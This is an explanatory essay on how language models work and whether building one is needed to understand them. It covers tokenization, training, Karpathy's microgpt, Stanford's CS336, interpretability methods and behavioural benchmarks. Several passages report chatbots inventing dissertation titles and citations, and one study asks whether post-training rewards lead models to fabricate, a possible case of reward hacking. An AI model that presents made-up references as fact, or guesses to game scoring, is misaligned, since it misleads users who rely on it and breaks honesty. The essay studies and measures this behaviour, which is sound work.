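# Does Understanding a Language Model Require Building One?

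## How a language model is made, and what understanding one can mean

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and repeatedly calculates what piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Teachers, researchers and ordinary users disagree about what a person has to know to understand a language model, and about whether writing one is the surest way to gain that understanding.

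*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers three popular chatbots gave when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave yet another, at MIT in 2007. All three sound like real dissertations in Kalai's field, but none has the right title or year. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

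Academic papers now contain many invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against scholarly indexes and subtracted the rate of unmatched references from before chatbots were common. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025 (the last four months are an extrapolation). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a *Lancet* study of biomedical papers that found a fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in early 2026. Invented citations also appear in court filings. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes $3,000 sanctions against two attorneys over a brief, filed in a Delaware federal court, that cited authorities an AI had made up.

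How much people know about DeepSeek's answer depends on their experience with language models. A regular user may know, from being misled before, that this chatbot's references need checking. Someone who once coded a small model knows more about where the title came from: the program produced it piece by piece through weighted random draws, and no step compared it with a library catalogue. The engineers who trained the model know that too. They also know what text it was trained on and what sort of answer was rewarded later in training, and they can inspect the numbers inside it. But to explain why it produced this title instead of "I don't know", they would usually have to do new research.

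### One sentence through the model

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) follows the words "So long and thanks for" through a model. First, a small program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. An algorithm builds the list of possible tokens. The most popular one starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the list is long enough. Current models typically have between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens, according to the course notes *Introduction to Large Language Models*. Common words stay whole, while "unbelievably" might be split into "un", "believ" and "ably", which is one reason models have been bad at counting the letters in a word.

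The network then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through dozens to over a hundred layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by weights, the numbers that determine what the model computes. A step called attention also mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" after "river" gets a different vector from "bank" after "paycheck". Finally, the network gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. In the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, though a real model would leave a little probability for the other tokens.

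The network only computes those probabilities. A few lines of ordinary code then sample from them by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. The code picks "all" if the number is below 0.44, "the" if it is between 0.44 and 0.77, and so on up the list. If it picks "all", it adds that to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This time "the" gets a probability of 0.77 and "your" gets 0.17, so about a third of all runs (0.44 × 0.77) will continue the sentence with "all the". Running a trained model like this is called inference. The same loop produces a dissertation title, and it repeats hundreds or thousands of times for a long answer.

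### Where the numbers come from

The weights start out random. Developers then set them in stages, of which pretraining is the first and by far the largest. The training program, which is the human-written code that adjusts the weights, feeds the network a passage of real text and compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next. The size of the miss is the loss. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer:

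loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

If the passage continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. A network that gave each of 100,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 11.5 every time. For every weight, the program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin compare the process to a parlour game, devised by Claude Shannon, in which a player guesses a text piece by piece and hears the right answer after every mistake.

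Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and Jurafsky and Martin divide this into three stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, they show it pairs of responses, of which a human or another model has chosen one and rejected the other, and adjust the weights to make the chosen one more likely. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, they give the model tasks with a clear right answer, such as mathematics problems, and reward it for correct results. All three stages change the same weights that pretraining set.

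The part of a language model that people write can be short. In *microgpt*, Andrej Karpathy published 200 lines of Python code that train and run a tiny model which makes up plausible names. He says the file contains the "full algorithmic content" of what is needed, and that "everything else is just efficiency." Code for large models runs to many thousands of lines, but people wrote it and can read it. Karpathy's model has 4,192 weights, while Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion. Reading those at one per second would take nearly thirteen thousand years. Whatever the model has learned about Paris is spread across weights that nobody wrote, so no line of code or single weight holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

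### Three kinds of knowledge

So there are at least three different things to know about a language model, and the invented dissertation raises a question for each.

*Recipe knowledge* is knowing how a model is made: the data, the architecture, the training stages and the code. It can answer the question of why anyone should expect models made this way to invent references at all. Kalai and colleagues give the most careful answer. Their argument is that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model as a judge, passing a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

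error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with real frequencies, and is normally small after pretraining. The middle term is small too when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday has 364 wrong answers for every right one, and no pattern from which to work it out, so a model that has not met the fact judges badly and therefore writes badly. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. Dissertation titles are presumably much like birthdays in this respect.

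Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer, and partly does. But most tests of models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so developers who tune their models to score well on such tests will tune them to guess.

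This is a good explanation, but knowing the stages of training, and even which stage introduced a problem, can still leave the cause open. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models from different points in training and found that the rate of fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward caused this rise is "Possibly, but not proven." Post-trained models also follow instructions, and a model that simply did as it was told when asked for sources would show much the same rise. Settling the question would require varying the reward during training and measuring how the fabrication rate changes.

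*Internal knowledge* is knowing what computations the trained weights carry out on a given input. It would explain, for example, why this model, on this prompt, gave a title when it could have declined. Knowing the recipe doesn't explain this, because the same recipe produced a model that declines in some cases and invents in others. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that mark whether a name is one the model can recall facts about. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how such signals work in one of the company's Claude models. A pattern of activity that leads to "I can't answer" is on by default, and a familiar name switches it off. Sometimes a name is familiar enough to do this even though the model has stored nothing else about the person, and the model then guesses. Asked for a paper by Andrej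 Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that other people wrote. When researchers suppressed the "familiar name" signals, the model went back to declining. This explains the model's answer by its internal computations, though it took a research team to find and the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

*Behavioural knowledge* means knowing, from a model's outputs, what it tends to do in which circumstances. Neither the training code nor a traced computation shows how often a chatbot will invent references when answering your questions. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 models in which the share of hallucinated citations ranged from 14% to 95%. As far as outsiders can tell, the broad recipe for all these models is the same, so anyone who wanted to know a particular model's rate had to test it.

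People use "knowing how it works" to mean both recipe knowledge and internal knowledge, which causes much of the dispute. Karpathy says that 200 lines contain everything needed, referring to the program that makes and runs the weights. Anthropic, whose engineers have far more than 200 lines, says of its own products that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do", referring to what the weights do once made. Both claims are true. When one person insists that nobody knows how language models work and another replies that any good student can code one in a weekend, they are usually talking about these two different kinds of knowledge.

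### Explaining, predicting and controlling

The word "understand" is also ambiguous. One can predict something without understanding it. Newman, in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, mentions the standard example of the barometer: one can predict its reading from an approaching storm, but the storm doesn't explain the reading; air pressure does. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires beyond prediction. Kelp sorts them into "explanationists", who think understanding is knowing a correct explanation, and "manipulationists", who think it is a kind of ability.

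Henk de Regt's test treats understanding as closer to an ability. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* he proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, in qualitative terms, without doing the exact calculation. The test suits language models unusually well because the exact calculation can always be done by running the model. Anyone who has the weights and fixes the random draws can in principle predict the output exactly, yet understand no more than before. De Regt's test requires them to foresee the kind of output before the run. By that standard, someone who once coded a small model understands something, since they can foresee that a model will fill gaps with plausible titles, though they could not have foreseen the Harvard title.

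A plausible explanation can also lead to a wrong prediction. Naboulsi reasoned that if rewards drive fabrication, post-training should increase it most where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, and registered that prediction before querying any model. The pattern did not appear. With 15 models, the study had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so the result is evidence against the idea but does not rule it out. A reviewer of *Understanding Scientific Understanding* objected that de Regt's conditions might allow just-so stories, explanations that are coherent and fit the facts only because someone made them up to fit. That concern clearly applies to explanations of why a chatbot said something.

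Control is another kind of understanding. In Naboulsi's experiments, asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. It also had a larger effect than asking for a longer answer. A user who knows this can get fewer invented references by not asking for references, without knowing why that works. Anthropic's researchers had a deeper kind of control when they switched on the "known answer" signals for Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about, and got it to say quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

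How much of each a person needs depends on what they are trying to do. In *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, de Jong and De Haro (2025) point out that a taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not know what to do when it breaks down. They propose testing understanding with what-if questions that differ by role. Someone who operates a device should be able to say what happens if the conditions of use change, and someone who designs it should be able to say what happens if its structure changes. They developed the account for physical devices and say that extending it to software needs more work. Still, it gives reason to doubt that one amount of understanding is right for everybody, and the views that follow differ partly in which people they are about.

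Some people think the best way to understand language models is to write the programs that train, run and analyse them, as programmers learn about compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions) by writing one. Others think most users only need to know how a model behaves in different circumstances, which they can learn from its outputs. A third group thinks it is enough to know how models are made, without making one.

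## The case for building one

Many who hold the builders' view are teachers. Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto run a Stanford course, CS336, in which students write a language model and most of the software around it. Liang gave the reason in a post quoted in *[course] stanford cs336 spring 2025*: "Researchers are becoming detached from the technical details of how LMs work." *Language Modeling from Scratch Overview and Tokenization* (2025), a student's notes on the opening lecture, gives its motto as "To understand it, you have to build it." In that lecture, Liang describes how researchers became detached. Around 2017, they wrote and trained their own models. A couple of years later, they downloaded one, such as Google's BERT, and trained it a little further. Now many of them only send prompts to a company's model. Each change let them work faster but left them knowing less about the models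 they study.

Stanford models the course on operating-systems classes in which students write a whole operating system. It gives them little starter code and warns that they will write at least ten times as much as in other classes. There are five assignments:

- **Basics.** Students write the tokenizer, the network and the optimizer (the code that adjusts the weights), then train a small model. They may use PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, only for its simplest operations. Even its ready-made linear layer, which is little more than a matrix multiplication, is off limits.
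- **Systems.** They measure where the program spends its time, write a faster version of attention for graphics chips (GPUs), and spread training over several chips.
- **Scaling.** They fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss of a large model from the losses of small ones. For this they send requests to a training service, on a fixed budget of computation.
- **Data.** They turn raw web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, into training text, removing junk, personal information and duplicates.
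- **Alignment and reasoning.** They use worked examples and then reinforcement learning to make a model better at mathematics problems.

Even in this course, students don't build everything from scratch. In the scaling assignment, the training service carries out the training runs, and in 2025 students applied reinforcement learning to Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, a model Alibaba had already trained.

Liang also limits what students should expect to learn. He separates mechanics (how the parts work), mindset (taking efficiency and scale seriously) and intuitions (which choices about data and design will work). The course can teach the first two, but intuitions only in part, because some of them come from working at a scale no university can afford. For some design choices, there may be no intuition to teach. *CS336* (2026), another set of notes, records the lecture's example, SwiGLU, a small network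 change that Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020 and most large models adopted. Nobody can yet justify it except by experiment, and Shazeer's own paper attributes its success to "divine benevolence".

Sebastian Raschka, who wrote the textbook *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)*, recommends building a model as probably the best and most efficient way to learn how these models work. He compares it to learning about cars by building a go-kart. A Formula 1 car would be too expensive and complicated for a beginner, but someone who builds a go-kart still learns how steering and a motor work, and can drive it on a track afterwards.

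Andrej Karpathy has written several small programs for building language models. His nanoGPT defines the network in roughly 300 lines of code and trains it with roughly 300 more. University of Delaware's *Large Language Models Part I* has engineering students train it on Shakespeare, letter by letter. His nanochat covers every stage of building a chatbot, including post-training and a web page for talking to it. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, quotes Karpathy as saying that its roughly 8,000 lines of code can train a model that holds a conversation in four hours on eight rented GPUs, for about $100. The smallest of the programs is microgpt, from February 2026.

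### Feynman and Vico

Builders like to quote the physicist Richard Feynman, whose blackboard at his death in 1988 carried the line "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Pragmatic AI Labs' *What I Cannot Create, I Do Not Understand* takes it as advice to write the core parts of a model before using a ready-made framework. Read strictly, though, Feynman's sentence is a test of understanding rather than a method for acquiring it. It implies that if you understand something, you could create it. Someone who learned everything from books and could now write a language model would pass the test without having written one. It also doesn't follow that everyone who has created a thing understands it.

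The case for building a model depends on a claim that the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico made in 1710. He wrote that the true and the made are interchangeable, so we fully know only what we have made ourselves. In his view, God can know nature because God made it, while people can know geometry, whose figures they construct, and (as he argued later) their own laws and history. People wrote the program that trains a language model, so on Vico's principle they can know that program, but the program set the model's weights. His principle therefore supports the view that building a model teaches people how it is trained, but gives little support to the view that building it teaches them what goes on inside the finished model.

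### Karpathy's 200 lines, part by part

The case for building a language model is easiest to judge by looking at a specific program, and microgpt is short enough to read in full. Each part of it corrects a common misconception.

**Data.** The program reads a file of 32,033 first names and shuffles them. Each name is one document, as a web page would be for a large model. Karpathy points out that a conversation with ChatGPT is also just a "funny looking" document, which the model continues. Many users imagine that a model answers by searching its training text. Anyone who writes microgpt can see otherwise, because the code that produces new names never goes back to the old ones. All it has is the alphabet and 4,192 weights. (When a chatbot does search the web, separate software does the searching.)

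The tokenizer gives each letter a number from 0 to 25 and uses a 27th symbol to mark where a name begins and ends, so "emma" becomes six tokens. The numbers are arbitrary labels, and Karpathy says they might as well be emoji. The model receives only these labels, without the spelling and some of the meaning that a reader gets from a word, and has to learn from the data how each label behaves.

**Automatic differentiation.** Training adjusts each weight by its gradient, the slope of the loss as that weight increases. The program finds the gradient by recording how each number was calculated from earlier ones, then working backwards from the loss. Karpathy's example has two inputs, a = 2 and b = 3, and a result

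L = a × b + a = 8

Here a affects L through the product, at a rate of b = 3, and directly, at a rate of 1. The gradient for a is 3 + 1 = 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004. The program does the same for all 4,192 weights, multiplying the rates along each path and adding the results. These gradients are the only feedback the model gets in training, and calculating them takes only the chain rule from school calculus.

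**Network.** Each letter looks up a list of 16 numbers in one table, and its position in the name looks up another 16 in a second table. The program adds the two lists. Then comes attention. From each letter's vector the weights compute three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. To process the second "m" in "emma", the program multiplies that letter's query with the key of every letter so far, which gives each of them a score:

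score = (query · key) ÷ √d

where d is the length of the vectors, here 4. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Four of these "heads" run side by side. After that, a small two-layer network processes each position separately, and a last table turns the result into 27 scores, one for each possible next symbol.

Someone who has coded attention as a weighted average is less likely to be misled by the word's suggestion of awareness. They will also know that attention is the only place where information passes from one letter to another. Karpathy suggests, with an explicit "might", that the query at the second "m" could look for recent vowels. The code allows such a pattern, but finding out whether this model learned it would take a separate investigation.

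**Optimizer.** The simplest rule would move each weight a little against its gradient. Microgpt uses a refinement called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and makes the change

new weight = old weight − step size × m ÷ √v

A weight moves steadily when its gradients keep the same sign and hardly moves when the sign keeps changing. The few lines of code that make these updates treat all 4,192 weights alike and contain nothing about names. The trained model has learned that "q" and "u" go together and that three consonants in a row are rare, though no programmer wrote either rule. If the same code were run on a file of city names, the model would learn the spelling patterns of those instead.

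The program's training loop goes through these steps one name at a time. It covers 1,000 names, only about 3% of the list, in about a minute on Karpathy's laptop. The right answers come from the names themselves, so no person has to label anything. The line that changes the weights is inside this loop, so learning stops when the loop ends, before the program generates its first name. A chatbot's weights also don't change as users talk to it, though many users believe they do. A company may well train on their conversations later, but that is a separate run of a separate program.

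**Sampling.** The last few lines of the program draw one symbol at a time until they draw the end marker. They also divide the scores by a number called the temperature, which products often describe as "creativity". Karpathy sets it to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the scores, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", "all" would go from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. The program then prints twenty names, including "anna" and "lara" but also "karai", "vialan" and "kaina".

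Karpathy sees no difference in kind between a made-up name such as "karia" and a falsehood that ChatGPT presents with confidence. The same sampling loop does produce both, and it doesn't check for truth. But microgpt, as a model of names, has no facts to be right or wrong about, so a builder could draw too broad a conclusion from it. The interpretability work in the first section found that large models have internal signals that mark whether a name is familiar, and a default towards declining when it isn't. Building microgpt wouldn't lead someone to expect either of these.

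### Checking the loss by hand

A builder can also work out beforehand what some of the numbers should be. Before training, the weights are small random numbers, so the model should have almost no preference among the 27 symbols and give each a probability of about 1/27. The loss should then be

−ln(1/27) = ln 27 ≈ 3.30

In Karpathy's run, the first name gives a loss of 3.37, which is about right for a single name and slightly uneven starting weights. A first loss of 8 would mean that the model was giving high probability to wrong answers from the start, probably because the initial weights were too large. A first loss of 0.5 would be more worrying, since an untrained model can only do that well if the answer has leaked into its input.

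By the end the loss is around 2.37, which corresponds to a perplexity of e^2.37 ≈ 10.7. The model is now as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 10.7 equally likely symbols, down from 27 at the start. CS336 ranks its students' models by perplexity. In an earlier lecture that used the same list of names, Karpathy got a loss of about 2.45, or a perplexity of 11.6, from a plain table of how often each letter follows each other letter. After a minute of training, then, the attention model's perplexity is roughly one lower than the table's. Larger models and longer training widen the gap a great deal, but a student who has seen this comparison will probably ask what a simple method would have scored when they see an impressive loss.

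### A program that looks inside a model

Training a model teaches recipe knowledge. The builders' view also includes writing programs that analyse a finished model, which can yield some internal knowledge. Activation patching, a standard method, copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A laptop can run it on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

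Suppose the question is where GPT-2 keeps track of the country in "The capital of France is". The programmer proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a second prompt that matches the first token for token except in one place: "The capital of Italy is". Each has five tokens.
2. Run the France prompt and save the vector at each of the five tokens as it enters each layer and as it leaves the last one. That makes 65 vectors.
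3. Choose a score. The usual one is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Say this comes to +4 on the France prompt and −3 on the Italy prompt.
4. Run the Italy prompt again, but overwrite one vector with its saved counterpart from the France run. Let the rest of the model carry on from there, and record the new score.
5. Convert the result into a fraction of the gap:

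recovered = (patched score − Italy score) ÷ (France score − Italy score)

If the patched run scores +2.6, that single vector has recovered (2.6 + 3) ÷ 7, or 80%, of the difference between the two prompts.

6. Repeat for all 65 vectors and lay the results out as a grid of layers against tokens.

Parts of the grid are predictable, as the first loss was. Patching "The", "capital" or "of" must do nothing, because those words come before the country and attention only reaches backwards, so their vectors are identical in both runs. Patching the country as it enters the first layer must recover everything, since that is the only difference between the prompts. Patching "is" as it leaves the last layer must also recover everything, because the prediction comes from that vector alone. If any of these results is different, the program has a bug. The programmer doesn't know beforehand, however, at which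 layers the information about the country moves from the country's position to the final word.

The same method can transfer something more abstract than a country. Bau Lab's *Week 0*, from a course on analysing the insides of models, describes an experiment in which Todd and colleagues (2024) gave a model a list of opposites ("arrive:depart, small:big, hot:cold") and extracted the pattern of activity that its attention heads produced. When they inserted this pattern into an unrelated prompt, "The word 'fast' means", the model continued with "slow". The new prompt contained no opposites, so the inserted pattern must have carried something like the instruction to give one.

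Someone who writes the program learns how much the finished grid or striking example in such papers depends on choices a reader hardly notices. If the programmer replaces Italy with a country whose name the tokenizer splits into two pieces, the positions no longer line up. Some effects shrink or vanish when measured by probability instead of raw scores. GPT-2 may well score a word like "the" above either capital, in which case the grid explains only how the model ranks two words below its top prediction. The programmer also learns that a high number shows that information about the country passes through that point, but not how the model turns "France" into "Paris". I think the best single argument for building is that it teaches how far to trust a result, which papers convey badly.

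It doesn't require training a model, though. A person could patch GPT-2 without ever having written an optimizer, and could also train several small models without looking inside them.

### What the argument rests on

The builders' case has three premises, and they aren't equally strong.

One premise is that writing code exposes gaps in understanding that a reader can miss. In the gradient example, most readers will accept that a affects L in two ways. A programmer also has to decide how to combine the two contributions, and one who overwrites the first instead of adding to it will get a gradient of 3 when the correct answer is 4. The program will still run without an error message, so the programmer will find the mistake only by changing a slightly and checking how L changes, a test that Karpathy includes in an early version of the code. Writing code therefore exposes this gap only if the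 programmer also tests the program, and working the example on paper would expose it too. The premise supports doing exercises of some kind, and code has the advantage that the computer can check the answers.

Another premise is that the abstractions hiding a model's workings from its users often fail, so people need to understand what they hide. *CS336 Lecture 1*, another set of notes on Liang's lecture, calls these abstractions leaky and still evolving. MLSystems Book Newsletter's *The Builder's Gap* (2026) supports the premise with a story from an event during NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The writer asked a room of hundreds of machine-learning engineers who had built any part of PyTorch, and three people raised their hands, all from Meta's PyTorch team. Nobody answered when the writer asked what happens between the line of code that requests the gradients and the chip that computes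 them. The newsletter treats this gap in knowledge as expensive. But the story could equally support the opposite case, since hundreds of people in the room were evidently working with PyTorch professionally without knowing this.

The last premise, that new research requires knowledge of the whole stack, is well supported. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the table of scores grows with the square of the text's length, and moving that table in and out of a chip's slower memory takes much of the time. FlashAttention, which CS336 students write for themselves, works through the scores in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and never stores the full table, without changing the mathematics. Inventing it required knowing both what attention computes and how the chip moves data. Such gains add up, and *Language Modeling from Scratch Overview and Tokenization*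 mentions a 44-fold improvement in the efficiency of training on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images. But this premise is about people who want to improve models, so it doesn't give a lawyer who checks citations a reason to write an optimizer.

### Necessary, or only the best way?

Builders make two different claims, often together. The strong claim is that nobody understands a language model without building one. Liang makes this claim in his motto, though the lecture ties it to fundamental research, which it says requires a full understanding of the technology. Karpathy went further in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, where he endorsed Feynman's line and called building the code "the only way to go". Raschka makes the weaker claim that people learn more, or learn faster, by building than by the alternatives. In its official course description, Stanford promises a comprehensive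 understanding to students who build a model but doesn't claim that building is the only way to get one, which is closer to Raschka's position than to Liang's motto.

Defenders of the strong claim have trouble saying where building should stop. Microgpt uses Python's logarithms and random numbers. CS336 students use PyTorch's matrix multiplication, and none of them makes a chip. If we understand only what we have built, the students don't understand those parts, yet they manage perfectly well. Defenders have to say which parts a person must build and which they may take on trust, and any sensible answer will depend on what the person wants to do. The claim also faces clear counterexamples. One is a careful reader who has never written a line of code but knows how sampling works, and so can predict that a model will invent dissertation titles. This is the kind of prediction de Regt's test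 requires.

None of this refutes the weaker claim, but that claim is about teaching, and the experience of teachers and keen students can't settle it. People who finish a course as demanding as CS336 chose to take it, and would probably have learned a good deal from a book too. A fair test would give similar learners the same number of hours, have some build a model and others study worked explanations, and then ask both groups to predict what a model will do.

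Karpathy asks for less in his guide to microgpt than in his interview. He walks an "interested reader" through finished code, invites them to change the data or the size of the model, and concludes that whoever understands microgpt understands "the algorithmic essence". Reading and tinkering might be enough for that. One commenter on the code describes a version that writes melodies instead of names: "They sound weird but I learned the stuff". Another never touched the code files and had an AI agent write a complete version from high-level guidance. Both ended up with a working model, but only the first reports having learned how it works.

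## The case for studying behaviour alone

Most people who use a language model will never build one. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents needs to know how often it makes cases up, and whether some ways of asking are safer than others. The lawyer can learn both from the chatbot's answers. The same is true of researchers who study how those answers affect people or vary from one language to another. Those who favour studying behaviour alone say that none of these people needs to know about the code or the weights.

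### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. In what Dennett calls the physical stance, the player starts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, and traces the effects of each input through the circuits. In the design stance, the player assumes that every part works as intended and predicts the move by following the program's instructions. In the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as having information and goals, and predicts that it will make the most sensible move given the rules, the position and the aim of winning. Dennett thinks it is a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs, since the answer doesn't change the prediction.

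The intentional stance takes far less work than the physical stance because it ignores nearly all the detail the physical stance needs. Llama 3.1 405B performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a person doing one operation a second would need roughly 26,000 years to predict a single token by working through the arithmetic. The same person can tell in a moment that the model, asked to translate a menu into French, will answer in French. The intentional stance can also be more accurate in practice, because nobody can finish the calculations the physical stance requires. By 1971, Dennett writes, the best chess computers had become "too complex for even their own designers" to predict from the program. A player could predict the machine's move better by looking for the best move and expecting the machine to play it.

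The drawback of the intentional stance is that it involves assuming the machine is well designed for its goal. Its predictions fail wherever the design has a weakness, and people who rely on it get no warning of this. For example, anyone who thinks of a chatbot as a well-read assistant trying to help would expect it to give the right title for Kalai's dissertation or admit to not knowing. But Dennett also says that when a person is too unpredictable to treat as rational, we go by the patterns we have seen in that person's responses, which he counts as a kind of design stance. Much behavioural knowledge of language models is like this. Experienced users predict what a chatbot will do with an obscure reference by remembering what it did with earlier ones, rather than by working out what a rational assistant would do.

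In Dennett's account, the intentional stance suits someone playing against the computer, the design stance suits someone redesigning it, and the physical stance suits someone repairing it. His argument therefore favours behavioural knowledge for users, but not for everyone.

### Experiments and conversations

In a 2019 *Nature* article, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues called for a science of "machine behaviour". *MacBehaviour* (2024), which presents software for running experiments on language models, describes the idea as borrowing psychology's focus on "observable responses to structured stimuli". Rahwan and colleagues also drew on the study of animals, in which biologists ask how a behaviour works, how it develops, what function it serves and how it evolved. The first two questions concern a machine's internal workings and its training, so the article supports studying behaviour more strongly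 than it supports studying behaviour alone.

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) propose giving language models the kinds of experiment that psychologists designed for people. They expect this to become more valuable as models become more powerful and more opaque. Experiments give more control than watching a chatbot, because the experimenter changes one thing in the prompt, keeps the rest the same and compares the answers. Naboulsi's experiments on asking for citations worked this way.

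However, tests written for people can mislead when given to a language model. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' descriptions of their own personality differ from how they behave. To find out whether a chatbot tends to guess, it is therefore better to give it questions it can't answer than to ask it. The paper also warns that many psychological tasks carry cultural assumptions that may not transfer to machines, and that a test may have appeared in a model's training text. It recommends combining behavioural experiments with interpretability, so it only partly supports studying behaviour alone.

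In his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, advises readers to try AI on everything they do, unless law or ethics forbids it. They don't need a laboratory to do this. His reason is that AI systems have uneven abilities, and can succeed at one task but fail at another that looks equally hard to a person. Mollick calls the boundary between such tasks a jagged frontier, and he thinks people who know their own work well are best placed to find where it lies in that work.

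Experienced users notice things that test scores leave out. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second on a widely used index of general ability. According to the Chinese outlet GeekPark's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), Mollick found it erratic and odd, with no visible progress over earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more to do to make its models pleasant to work with. These are impressions from a small number of heavy users, and Mowshowitz notes that some people like the model. Still, anyone choosing an assistant would want to know about them, and could not have learned of them from the index.

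Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, argues for learning about models by talking to them. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, she said that each conversation with a model is highly informative because it helps predict other conversations, and that a hundred well-chosen questions can reveal more than thousands of slight variations on one. Askell could ask colleagues how the model was trained and about its weights, but she still talks to it to find out what it is like.

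### Similar recipes, different behaviour

The best argument for behavioural knowledge is that models with similar recipes behave very differently. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models thousands of hard factual questions in law, health, software and other fields, in a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain the method. The models get no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, since declining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" leaves out the correct answers:

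hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or giving a partial one, when it doesn't get a question right. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis describes these wrong answers as guesses, though some may come from false information that the model absorbed in training.

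A model with a low hallucination rate can still know less than one with a higher rate. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 4% of the rest, so it was wrong on only about 2% of the whole test. Opus 5.5's net score from Artificial Analysis, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 48. Together with its 50% hallucination rate, this implies that Opus got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Opus because it gets more of them right, but Argon would be much safer for someone who can't check.

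A user could not have worked out any of this from the recipe. The companies appear to share the same broad recipe, and the guessing incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe applies to all of them, so neither explains the difference between 59% and 4%. Jackson and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably predict the hallucination rate either. In their 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%.

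The difference between Astra and Argon very likely comes from how they were made, probably from what each company rewarded in post-training, and an engineer at Google may know why Argon declines so often. But companies keep most of those details private, and even the engineer would have to run a test to get the figure of 4%. (How well makers can predict such results is discussed later.) For someone choosing between two chatbots, the test result is more useful than anything the companies have published about how they made them.

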